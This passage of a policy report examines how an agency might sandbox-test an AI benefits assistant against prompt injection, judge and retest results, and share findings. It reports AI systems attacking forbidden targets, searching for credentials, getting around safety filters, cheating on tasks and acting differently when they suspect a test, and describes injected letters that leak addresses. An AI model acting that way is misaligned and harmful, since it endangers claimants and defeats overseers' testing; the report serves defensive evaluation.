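Leaving out one row can change the result. Without the permissions row, the table above gives Weak instead of Absent. The vendor wants a sale and the agency may have a launch date, so neither should choose the rows alone. The operator could propose the list before the test, let both object in writing, and publish any disagreement alongside the result. Two reviewers could also grade the evidence separately, since telling Weak from Moderate takes judgement.

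#### Whether a minimum is too strict

The deployment claims in all four of Singh and colleagues' worked examples are graded Weak or Absent. In their wider comparison, no family of sandboxes had Strong evidence that results carry over from simulation to reality. At present, nearly every ambitious claim would therefore get a low grade under the rule, so it is a poor way to rank products.

The weakest-link rule also hides how many dimensions are weak, because one weak dimension produces the same cap as five. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden goals undetected. The reviewers objected more to a pattern of weakness across the evidence than to any single test. Only two of five tests of stealth meaningfully supported the argument, and two others were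 weak evidence against it. The agency should publish all the grades so that readers can see such a pattern.

The rule could also be too strict for a system with independent safeguards. If the input filter and the narrow record search would each stop a leak, one failing doesn't invalidate the claim. Singh and colleagues' definition allows for this because it includes in the minimum only dimensions that are necessary on their own. But the agency must show that the safeguards are independent. If the search uses the claimant's letter to select which household's records to open, one false letter could defeat both.

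These objections weaken the case for using the rule to choose between products, but the rule should still limit what an agency claims. An agency can still deploy an assistant on Weak evidence if the possible harm is small, but it should then say that it is accepting a risk, not that the test showed the assistant to be secure.

### Why results may not carry over

#### Attackers change their methods

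The attackers who matter most will design their letters after the test, perhaps with a stronger model than the testers had. Old tests also stop being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacking model it had not used to generate training data. This was a sensible way to check that Astra had learned more than how to recognise one attacker. The benefits agency could likewise bring in a new tester for the final round, though even a new tester can't try attacks that are developed after the test.

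#### Instructions, data and permissions differ

Changes in an assistant's instructions can matter as much as changes in its model. OpenAI ran several models through workplace tasks that a careless agent could get badly wrong, with and without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval. The rate of unintended outcomes was:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
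| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol did slightly better than Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how a ranking could depend on the instructions. In another test that OpenAI reported, AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited it more clearly. An agency that shortens its assistant's instructions after the test to save money may therefore be deploying an assistant it hasn't tested.

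The sandbox and the deployed system can also differ in their data and permissions. Real letters may be longer and messier than invented ones. Someone may give the live account an extra permission to solve an unrelated problem and forget to remove it.

#### Caseworkers approve without reading

No published study appears to measure how often benefits caseworkers approve an AI assistant's drafts without reading them. Singh and colleagues list human behaviour among the main gaps in sandbox evidence, because people can mask a system's failures or respond too late. They recommend recording missed and late interventions, and separating what the system did correctly by itself from what an operator had to correct.

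The effect could be large. If caseworkers in a quiet test room reject 80 of 100 harmful drafts, 20 get through. If they reject only 30 when they have three times as many cases, 70 get through, and the harm is three and a half times as great although the assistant hasn't changed. After launch, the agency could measure the effect by adding a few drafts with deliberate errors to the normal queue, on test claims that can't trigger payments. It should tell staff in advance that it will do this from time to time.

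#### The model changes

A new model can improve overall and still get worse at something the agency depends on. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, its most robust model at the time on one prompt injection benchmark, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A letter with a fake supervisor's approval might therefore be more likely to fool the system after an upgrade, even if the vendor is right that the new model is more secure overall.

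OpenAI reported similarly mixed results from a simulation of its internal coding work. Astra received about half as many serious flags for misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials.

#### Vendors tune to the test

A vendor that knows the test may train on similar attacks, or run the test under several conditions and report the best result. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered whether OpenAI had done this when it raised some of Astra's published scores. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gave barely any detail about one internal test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI later said it had revised Astra's scores on one health benchmark to correct a misconfiguration. The suspicion is unproven, but readers can't check it without the missing details.

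Singh and colleagues suggest comparing scores on public and private scenarios. If letters the vendor has seen succeed against its assistant 1% of the time and comparable unseen letters succeed 6% of the time, the agency should rely on the 6% figure. Building the test after the vendor has finished the product also helps. OpenAI did this with two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions.

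The weakest-link rule also gives some protection against tuning. A vendor that tunes its product may earn a better grade for resistance to attack, but the better grade can't raise the cap while the evidence from service is still Weak.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently once deployed. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model can recognise every test and still behave normally, so the agency's results are misleading only if recognition changes what the assistant does.

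#### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. This misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an example from AISI in which Claude Opus 4.5, when asked afterwards, identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of conversations in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

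A second method is to show a model a record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether someone had a real need for the answer. Each reply *v* counts as 1 for a test and 0 for real use, and the score for a record is the average over *K* questions:

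*P*(eval) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v_K*) ÷ *K*

They then calculated how often a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The results for the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models, the newest had the highest result.

The result depends on details that an agency could easily get wrong. Every model that judged the conversations rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a record accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Choosing unsuitable questions lowered a model's result by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this limit holds only if the models answer honestly, and nobody has tested whether they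 do.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check whether it differs between tests and real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference as a direction for scoring new prompts. The scores separated real conversations from test questions better than chance in all six models.

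The signal barely predicted what the models would say. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the correlation between the internal signal and the models' statements never exceeded 0.19. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models mentioned tests more often. The signal may partly reflect the difference between an exam question and ordinary chat, rather than awareness of being tested.

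#### Recent rates

Published rates vary widely because they come from different tests and count different things. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the most useful comparison, a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published on 3 November. They compared six models in a safety test and in similar real coding work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures for Anthropic's models from the company's latest system card.

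| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Arnesen, via Infobae | Reasoning that mentions a test, during the test | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Hsu and Arnesen, via Infobae | The same, during real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Apollo, via OpenAI | Stated awareness in GPT-6 Astra, at its two highest reasoning settings | 41.1% and 50.6% |
| Apollo, via OpenAI | Stated awareness in GPT-5.5, at the lower of those settings | 27.7% |
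| Anthropic, via cheema | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Anthropic, via cheema | The same, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |

The second row shows that models sometimes suspected they were being tested while doing real work for people. A model that makes this mistake in the benefits office might treat a real claimant's record as part of a test.

Like some American models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect safety tests, according to Neo Research findings reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

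#### What changes when a model suspects a test

Hsu and Arnesen tested whether models respect a warning, such as an error denying them access, or look for a way round it. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting injected instructions, presumably because they treated the warning itself as an attack. OpenAI has also described how a model might recognise a safety test and wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction to score well. Hsu and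 Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models.

This matters for the benefits assistant because the agency would be testing whether it follows instructions injected into letters. If the model detects that it is being tested, it may follow those instructions less often than it would in real letters, which would make the attack success rate look too low. It may instead follow them more often because it treats nothing in the test as real, and the rate would then look too high. The agency can't tell from the rate alone which is happening.

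Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested has small effects on behaviour in some models and large ones in others. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 showed far more awareness than earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the result holds up, one update made the model much more sensitive to being tested.

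#### What remains disputed

Evaluators disagree about how to report results once a model has noticed the test. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment for the same reason. Apollo published its results for Astra but said that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days for testing.

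OpenAI is more confident. It excluded every simulated coding task in which either Astra or Sol mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it can't remove cases in which a model recognised the simulation and didn't mention it.

Critics want companies to measure the effect of awareness as well as its frequency. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 barely estimates how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows only that the rate was 43% can't tell whether to trust the safety results more or less.

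More realistic tests should help, but perhaps not for long. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a newer generation of models may recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous one. Models can detect even simulations based on real conversations when a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers its measurements imperfect and thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers detect.

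#### What an agency can do

Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness alongside every safety result. The agency could also run the same letters twice, once as usual and once with a sentence saying that this is a test. If attacks succeed 6% of the time in the ordinary runs and 1% with the added sentence, the model's belief that it is being tested clearly affects its behaviour, and the agency should be wary of the lower figure. If both rates are 6%, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test in both sets of runs, and its successor may react differently.

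Narrowing the record search avoids this problem, because the limit applies whatever the model believes.

### What a sandbox shows well

A sandbox is good at showing that a flaw exists. If one letter makes the sandbox copy of the assistant draft a false payment change, the agency knows that the copy can fail in this way and only has to confirm that the deployed assistant has the same weakness. No number of failed attacks can show as conclusively that a flaw is absent. After Astra attacked none of the forbidden targets in one test, OpenAI pointed out that the test involved only two planted services, so it was limited evidence about other tasks.

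Testers can also show that a fix stops a known attack by running the attack before and after the fix, with everything else unchanged. This test does not show that the fix stops similar attacks.

Comparisons between versions are often more reliable than the rates themselves, because many of the sandbox's faults affect both versions. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. It is reasonable to believe from this that Astra resists attacks of this kind better, but not that 8.5% of attacks on a benefits assistant would succeed. The comparison would be weaker evidence if one model had recognised the test more often than the other, or if the deployed product used different instructions.

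### Comparing tests with real use

Very few people have checked sandbox results against what happened later. No public study appears to compare a government agency's attack tests with later attacks on the same system. Hsu and Arnesen's study comes closest, but it compares tests with everyday coding, not with security incidents.

So far, testers have mostly based their tests on incidents that had already happened. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with similar temptations, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. AISI likewise based its new test of Astra on attacks that models had already made on real software projects. These tests show that a sandbox can reproduce a known kind of incident, but not that anyone could have used one to predict it.

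OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding work is another way to narrow the gap. The company took 54,218 past tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both the old and the new model continue from there with simulated tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. To check realism, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from each pair. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI considers the results better evidence about its own internal use than about use by customers.

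The benefits agency could replay past cases in the same way before accepting a new model. The cases would contain real personal data, so the agency should replay them in its own protected systems rather than in a shared sandbox. The replay would reveal more about ordinary mistakes than about vulnerability to attacks, because most past letters contain no attack.

Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a robotics project that runs the same robot controllers in simulated and real tasks and checks whether they rank in the same order in both. An agency could test its sandbox in the same way. It would record how two versions of its AI system rank in the sandbox, then send harmless test letters to dummy claims in both live versions and see whether the ranking holds. If several agencies did this for a year, they would know much more than anyone does now about how well sandbox results carry over to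 live systems.

### Turning the result into a decision

The agency has four main options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | A severe failure has no affordable remedy, or the vendor won't allow enough testing | The vendor refuses to show which records the search opened |
| Fix and retest | The cause is clear and the vendor can remove it | The assistant trusts letters laid out like internal notes |
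| Approve with narrower permissions | The failure depends on a power the assistant can do without | The assistant no longer drafts changes to bank details |
| Approve with monitoring | Failures are rare, and staff can spot and undo them quickly | An irrelevant sentence sometimes appears in an explanation |

Before the test, the agency should write down which results would lead to which decision. Otherwise it may be tempted to call 10 leaks in 100 attempts acceptable because the launch is two weeks away.

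#### Estimating the harm

Testers measure how often attacks succeed, but the number of incidents also depends on how many people try. A rough estimate is:

incidents per year = *N* × *a* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

*N* is the number of letters per year, *a* the share that are attacks, *s* the attack success rate and *r* the share of harmful drafts that caseworkers reject. The benefits agency receives about 208,000 letters a year. If 1 in 1,000 is an attack, 3% of attacks succeed and caseworkers reject 80% of the harmful drafts, the agency can expect about 1.2 incidents a year. That rises to about 4.4 if caseworkers reject only 30%, and to about 44 if they reject only 30% and 1 in 100 letters is an attack.

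The sandbox provides *s* and perhaps an overly favorable value for *r*. The agency has to estimate *a* from its experience of fraud, and *a* may rise once people learn that an attack works. For each kind of harm, the agency should calculate the total using several values, which is more honest than choosing one.

#### Deciding on product A

Product A revealed an address in 10 of 100 attempts. Monitoring can't solve this, because nobody can take an address back once a violent former partner has read it. The agency should therefore not approve the product as it stands.

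Limiting the search to the claimant's household may not be enough, because the former partner may still be listed there. It would be safer to stop the record tool from returning addresses at all, so that the assistant can't pass them on. The testers would still have to repeat the attacks, because old case notes may mention an address. The agency could also stop the assistant from drafting changes to bank details and leave those changes to caseworkers. It should then rerun the ordinary cases, because the assistant may do its job worse without addresses.

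Singh and colleagues explain that if software enforces such a limit whatever the model does, the safety claim depends much more on that software than on the model. But someone still has to test that the software works, fails safely and can't be misled by the same letter that could mislead the model.

#### Approving with monitoring

Monitoring can reveal failures so rare that a sandbox test would probably miss them. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare problems, including the model getting around safety filters or faulty permission controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases would have only about a 4% chance of appearing in a test of 400, but the agency could expect about 21 such failures in 208,000 letters.

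Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the alerts in time. Staff and monitors caught 7 of the 12 successful attacks on product A within a day, so holding payment changes for a day probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Before approving a system that relies on monitoring, the agency should name who reads the alerts, how quickly they must respond and who may switch the assistant off. It could start with one office and a limited number of cases, so that an early mistake affects fewer people.

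### When to test again

Every approval should have an end date, perhaps six months away, because attackers' methods improve even if the assistant never changes. Some events call for an earlier retest:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model | Ordinary cases, known attacks, automated search and the check for evaluation awareness |
| Anyone changes the instructions or a filter's settings | Ordinary cases and known attacks; a new search if the change is large |
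| The assistant gains a tool, a data source or a permission | The threat model, then the full campaign |
| Researchers publish a new method of attack | An automated search using that method |
| A real attack succeeds, or nearly does | The same attack in the sandbox, then variations on it |
| Caseworkers' workload or approval screen changes | The test of how many harmful drafts they reject |
| Test letters leak, or the vendor has seen them | The same goals with new letters |
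| The operator discovers a fault in the sandbox | Every test that the fault could have affected |

The contract should require notice of model updates and, if possible, let the agency keep the old version until the retest is finished. Other changes are easier to miss, such as a gradual change in caseworkers' behaviour. If they used to reject 8% of drafts and now reject 1%, the assistant may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading them.

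The agency doesn't have to pause the service for every retest. After a small change in wording, it might run the known attacks overnight. But if a change would let the assistant approve payments without a caseworker, the earlier approval of the system doesn't cover that power, and the agency should keep it switched off until the test campaign is complete.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

A named senior official at the benefits agency should accept the remaining risk, ideally the person responsible for the benefit. That person is accountable for harm to claimants and can narrow the assistant's permissions or stop using it. The operator can vouch for how it ran the test, but it doesn't know how much fraud or delay the agency can tolerate. The vendor should fix faults and report changes, but it has an interest in a favourable decision.

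The official needs a short document stating:

- the claim and its weakest grade
- the estimated number of incidents, with the assumptions behind it
- the threats that nobody tested
- the permissions and monitoring on which the approval depends
- the date on which the approval ends
- any objection from the testers, in their own words

The last item guards against a summary that turns a tester's serious doubt into a minor reservation.

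An official can reasonably accept some financial losses on the agency's behalf, especially if the agency repays victims quickly. Accepting a danger to someone in hiding is much harder to justify, since that person gains little from faster paperwork and was never asked to take the risk. The agency should set a separate, much stricter limit for that harm before testing begins, and savings elsewhere should not offset a failure to meet it.

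## Sharing findings between agencies, vendors and other testers

When an agency finishes testing its benefits assistant, the vendor can use the findings to repair the product, agencies already using it can protect themselves, and agencies about to buy it can ask better questions. A fraud ring could use much of the same information, so the sandbox operator has to decide who receives which findings and when.

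### What there is to share

| What the operator could share | Who needs it | What its release could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Buyers, senior officials, the public | Readers may treat a pass as a promise of security, or hold a failure against a vendor that has since fixed it |
| Measured rate | Buyers comparing products, other testers | It misleads without the attacker's access and number of attempts, and it tells attackers which product is weakest |
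| Type of flaw | The vendor, agencies with the same product, other testers | It narrows an attacker's search, especially before a fix exists |
| The attack itself | The vendor's engineers and whoever checks the fix | Others can copy it, and it becomes useless as a test |
| The fix | Every agency using the product | Attackers can work back to the flaw and use it on agencies that haven't updated |

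Sharing the type of flaw usually gives the most help for the least risk. If the operator tells another agency that the assistant trusts text laid out like an internal note, that agency can check its own copy without seeing a working attack letter. Publishing the same description before a fix exists is still risky, because a capable attacker could write the letter from it.

Fixes can also interrupt ordinary work. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributed a series of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies to patches for flaws that AI had found. An agency that receives a new filter for its assistant should test it on ordinary cases before switching it on.

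Security teams often mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may share something. Red limits sharing to the people addressed, amber to the recipient's organisation and perhaps its clients, and green to the wider security community. Clear allows sharing with anyone. The operator could mark its attack letters red, its warnings to agencies amber and its final summary clear. The labels are only a convention, so they can't override a public-records request.

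### The path of one finding

Suppose the testers find that a letter formatted like one of the agency's internal notes makes the assistant put a stranger's address in its explanation, and that two other agencies already use the same product. The timetable in this example is invented, but it broadly follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice for flaws in ordinary software.

On day 1, the testers repeat the attack, save the logs and record every version. They rule out a fault in the sandbox, such as an address left over from another user's test, and check whether anyone already knows about the flaw. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes a similar check at Idaho National Laboratory, which handles reports for CISA. Analysts there search the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and their own past cases, then open a case and put the finder in touch with the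 vendor.

On day 2, the operator sends the vendor the logs, a description of the harm and half of the successful letters, keeping the other half for the retest. The vendor gets its model from a larger developer, so the sandbox's rules should let the vendor pass the report on to that developer if the model is at fault.

The hardest decision is when to warn the other two agencies. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the aim is for CISA, the vendor and the person who reported the flaw to disclose it at the same time. This gives attackers less chance to learn about the flaw before users do. But if the operator waited until then to warn the other two agencies, they would go on exposing addresses throughout the repair period.

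It would be better to send them a private warning on day 3. The warning could advise them to stop the record tool from returning addresses, and to search past explanations for addresses that belong to someone else. It doesn't have to explain how the attack works. If either agency finds a real leak, it should tell the person in danger immediately, regardless of the timetable.

The vendor then has a fixed period for repairs. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long published vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report by default, whether or not a fix is ready. Without a deadline, a vendor could delay publication by delaying the repair. The operator might allow more time if a fix is nearly finished and both agencies have removed the addresses, or less if somebody is already using the attack.

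Around day 40, the testers check the fix with the letters they held back and a new automated search. If the fix holds, the vendor releases it to all three agencies at the same time. The operator publishes a notice on day 75, after the agencies have had about a month to install the fix. The notice lists the affected versions, describes the flaw in a sentence or two, and gives the success rates before and after the fix, but leaves out the letters. If the vendor never fixed the flaw, the operator should say so in the notice and advise agencies to keep addresses away from the assistant.

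An outsider might find the flaw first. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires federal agencies to have a way to receive unsolicited reports of security flaws. Each agency must also publish a policy covering all its internet-accessible systems, which would include the website where claimants upload documents. CISA says the policy must promise not to pursue legal action against researchers who try in good faith to follow it. Because the promise comes from the benefits agency, the agency should also get the vendor to agree to it.

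### The channels, and which of them are open

Executive Order 14409 called for the classified assessment of AI models and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse with the help of the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. It was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse opened on 14 July 2026 as Gold Eagle.

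When the clearinghouse launched, the White House declined to name the companies taking part, Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. It also hadn't said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

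Gold Eagle now has working software. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says the software takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements become cases in VINCE, CISA's system for coordinating disclosure. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says people can report anonymously but must leave contact details to join the discussions with the vendor. An agency preparing to report should check that it has the right website, because CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* says that after 17 November 2026 CISA accepts reports only through a new version of the system, VINCE-NT.

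The clearinghouse mainly exists because AI tools now find flaws in conventional software faster than people can sort them. The benefits agency's report instead describes a weakness in an AI system, though this could still count as a software vulnerability. In 2025 Microsoft assigned an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that allowed instructions hidden in an email to expose a user's data. But an attack on a language model may work once in ten attempts, and reviewers who expect a flaw to behave the same way every time could dismiss the report as impossible to reproduce.

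In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, former CISA chief information officer Bob Costello argues that Gold Eagle could help local governments that can't look for flaws themselves. Shane Barney, former security chief of the US immigration service, thinks companies may withhold findings, especially when a flaw has no fix yet, because they don't know what legal protection they would get.

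The AI Action Plan, a White House strategy from July 2025, proposed another channel, an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would pass warnings about threats to AI security between operators of critical infrastructure. Banks and utilities have had such centres for years. It is unclear whether the AI centre has opened.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It sorts the methods into categories and illustrates them with real cases and research demonstrations. A tester can use the catalogue to describe a flaw in terms that other testers recognise, but an agency can't use it to look up whether its own product is affected. In October 2024, MITRE also began an incident-sharing scheme. Organisations submit incidents, and trusted members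 receive anonymised reports of them.

CISA's AI playbook, published in January 2025, explains what a company should include when it voluntarily reports an AI incident or vulnerability, and how CISA may pass the information on. An agency could adapt the playbook's checklists for its own reports, but it would still need somewhere to send them.

| Channel | Members | What they share | Who can see it | Status and public results |
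|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS | More than ten federal agencies | Test methods, joint assessments and red-team exercises | Members | Operating; NIST's account of it gives no results |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon and unnamed companies | Reports of software flaws, and patches | Participants first, the public after disclosure | Operating; little public information on results |
| AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure operators, under the plan | Warnings about threats to AI security | Presumably members | Proposed in 2025; current status unclear |
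| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone can use it | Methods of attack and case studies | Everyone | Operating; a public catalogue |
| MITRE incident sharing | Organisations that submit incidents, and trusted members | Anonymised incidents | Members | Launched in 2024; results mostly private |
| CISA's AI playbook | Companies and agencies that choose to follow it | Incidents and vulnerabilities | Depends on the label the sender chooses | Published; a guide rather than a service |
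| Joint testing by national institutes | Testing bodies from several countries | Methods and results for unnamed models | Everyone, once published | Three exercises completed |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | None yet | AI evaluations | Not settled | A proposal |

The international exercises are a good example of matching disclosure to its purpose. Their methods were published without the models' names, which is enough for a tester but nearly useless to an agency choosing a product.

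TRAINS seems closest to what a shared sandbox needs, since its members already test together, but NIST says the taskforce's work concerns national security and public safety. None of these channels is designed to tell one benefits agency what another has found about the same assistant. The operator should therefore keep its own list of which agencies use each product and version, with a named contact at each. Otherwise the warning on day 3 could take weeks to reach the other agencies that use the product.

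### When one agency can rely on another's test

Suppose a housing agency wants to use the assistant that the benefits agency has tested. Repeating the whole campaign would waste scarce testers, but accepting the result unread would be careless. It can rely on the earlier test to the extent that four things match:

| What must match | What the housing agency should compare | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
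| Version | The model, document reader, tools and filters | Repeat the known attacks and the automated search |
| Configuration | The instructions and the filters' sensitivity | Repeat the known attacks and the ordinary cases |
| Permissions | What the assistant can search, open and change | Test every power that the first agency's assistant lacked |
| Threat model | Who can send documents, what they know and what they want | Test the missing attackers |

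Even if the first three match exactly, the threat model may not. Landlords might upload documents to the housing agency's system, and one of them could attack it to find a tenant who has moved out. The benefits agency never considered such an attacker, so the earlier test provides no evidence about that threat.

Some differences matter less. If the housing agency's assistant can search fewer records but is otherwise identical, the benefits agency's result for leaks probably overstates the housing agency's risk. A failure is also easier to reuse than a pass. An agency can act on a report that hidden instructions worked elsewhere even if its own settings differ, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary check. It needs all four to match before it can rely on a report that no attack worked.

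A small spot check can reveal a difference that nobody listed. In the invented results for product A, 12 of 400 letters succeeded, or 3%. The housing agency could pick one letter at random from each of the 40 templates and try them on its own copy. If nothing relevant has changed, about one should succeed, and there is less than a 1% chance that five or more would. If five or more do succeed, the agency should stop and look for the difference. Zero or one success would be weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since 40 letters are too few to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 5%.

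The housing agency also needs the full records, including the register of differences and the list of threats the testers left out. Its own senior official still has to accept the remaining risk, because the benefits agency's official had no authority to accept it for tenants.

#### What FedRAMP offers as a precedent

The US government already reuses security reviews of cloud services through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. An independent assessor checks a service against a standard list of security controls, such as encryption and limits on staff access. Once the service has an authorisation, a 2022 law requires other agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate for their use. Each agency still decides whether to let the service run on its systems, and can ask for more evidence if it shows a need.

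This avoids having every department ask the same provider the same questions. A shared sandbox could copy the standard package of evidence, the presumption in favour of reuse and the right to ask for more. The Pentagon's future assessment framework must similarly include procedures for relying on other agencies' work.

However, FedRAMP reviews how well a provider protects a service, not how a model in that service behaves. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Agriculture Department is sponsoring xAI's application for authorisation at FedRAMP's high level, while the health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office use xAI's Grok to varying degrees. In February, a coalition of more than 30 civic groups complained to the White House budget office about persistent failures in Grok's accuracy, neutrality and safety.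 xAI could secure Grok's servers without correcting those failures.

Attack test results can also go out of date sooner than FedRAMP evidence. An encryption method usually works the same way after a software update, but a model update can change how an assistant responds to a fake supervisor's note without altering any control on the FedRAMP list. Reused attack test results therefore need shorter expiry dates. The cloud provider also normally pays its FedRAMP assessor, which would be a bigger problem in attack testing because the results depend so much on how hard the tester tries.

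### Obstacles to sharing

#### Trade secrets

A vendor may object that a report reveals its instructions or the design of its filter. This objection is sometimes valid, but it rarely applies to the whole finding. The housing agency needs to know that the assistant revealed an address, in which version and under what permissions, but it doesn't need the text of the filter. The contract should list in advance what counts as secret, give the vendor a short period to object, and prevent it from treating a failure rate as a secret.

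#### Liability

Vendors also worry that a report will be used against them in court or by a regulator. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted that the law's core protections ran only until 30 September 2026. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing, states that they had already lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. It quotes a senior official as admitting that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

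In August the Senate passed an extension of the law to 11 December, but the House's rival bill did not include one. A vendor's lawyers would have to check what is now in force. Even a long renewal might not apply to every finding, because the law covers threat indicators and defensive measures. An attack letter probably qualifies, but it is less clear that a full test report would.

Without waiting for Congress, the operator can write into the sandbox's rules that agencies won't penalise a vendor merely for reporting a flaw promptly, but can still act if the vendor hides a flaw or doesn't fix it.

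#### Public-records law

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. If the attack letters are in the same document as the results, the agency may have to choose between releasing something dangerous and fighting to withhold the whole document. The Act has exemptions, including one for confidential commercial information, but an agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

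The operator can make sharing easier by keeping three separate documents from the start: a summary fit for publication, a technical report for agencies and the vendor, and a record of the attacks. State agencies have their own public records laws, which may protect less information from disclosure than federal law does, so the operator should ask about those laws before sending a state benefits office anything that needs to stay confidential.

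#### Published attacks

Vendors can tune their products to a test letter once it is public, which is why NIST withholds its AITE test data. But if the operator never publishes any letters, outsiders have to trust its scoring.

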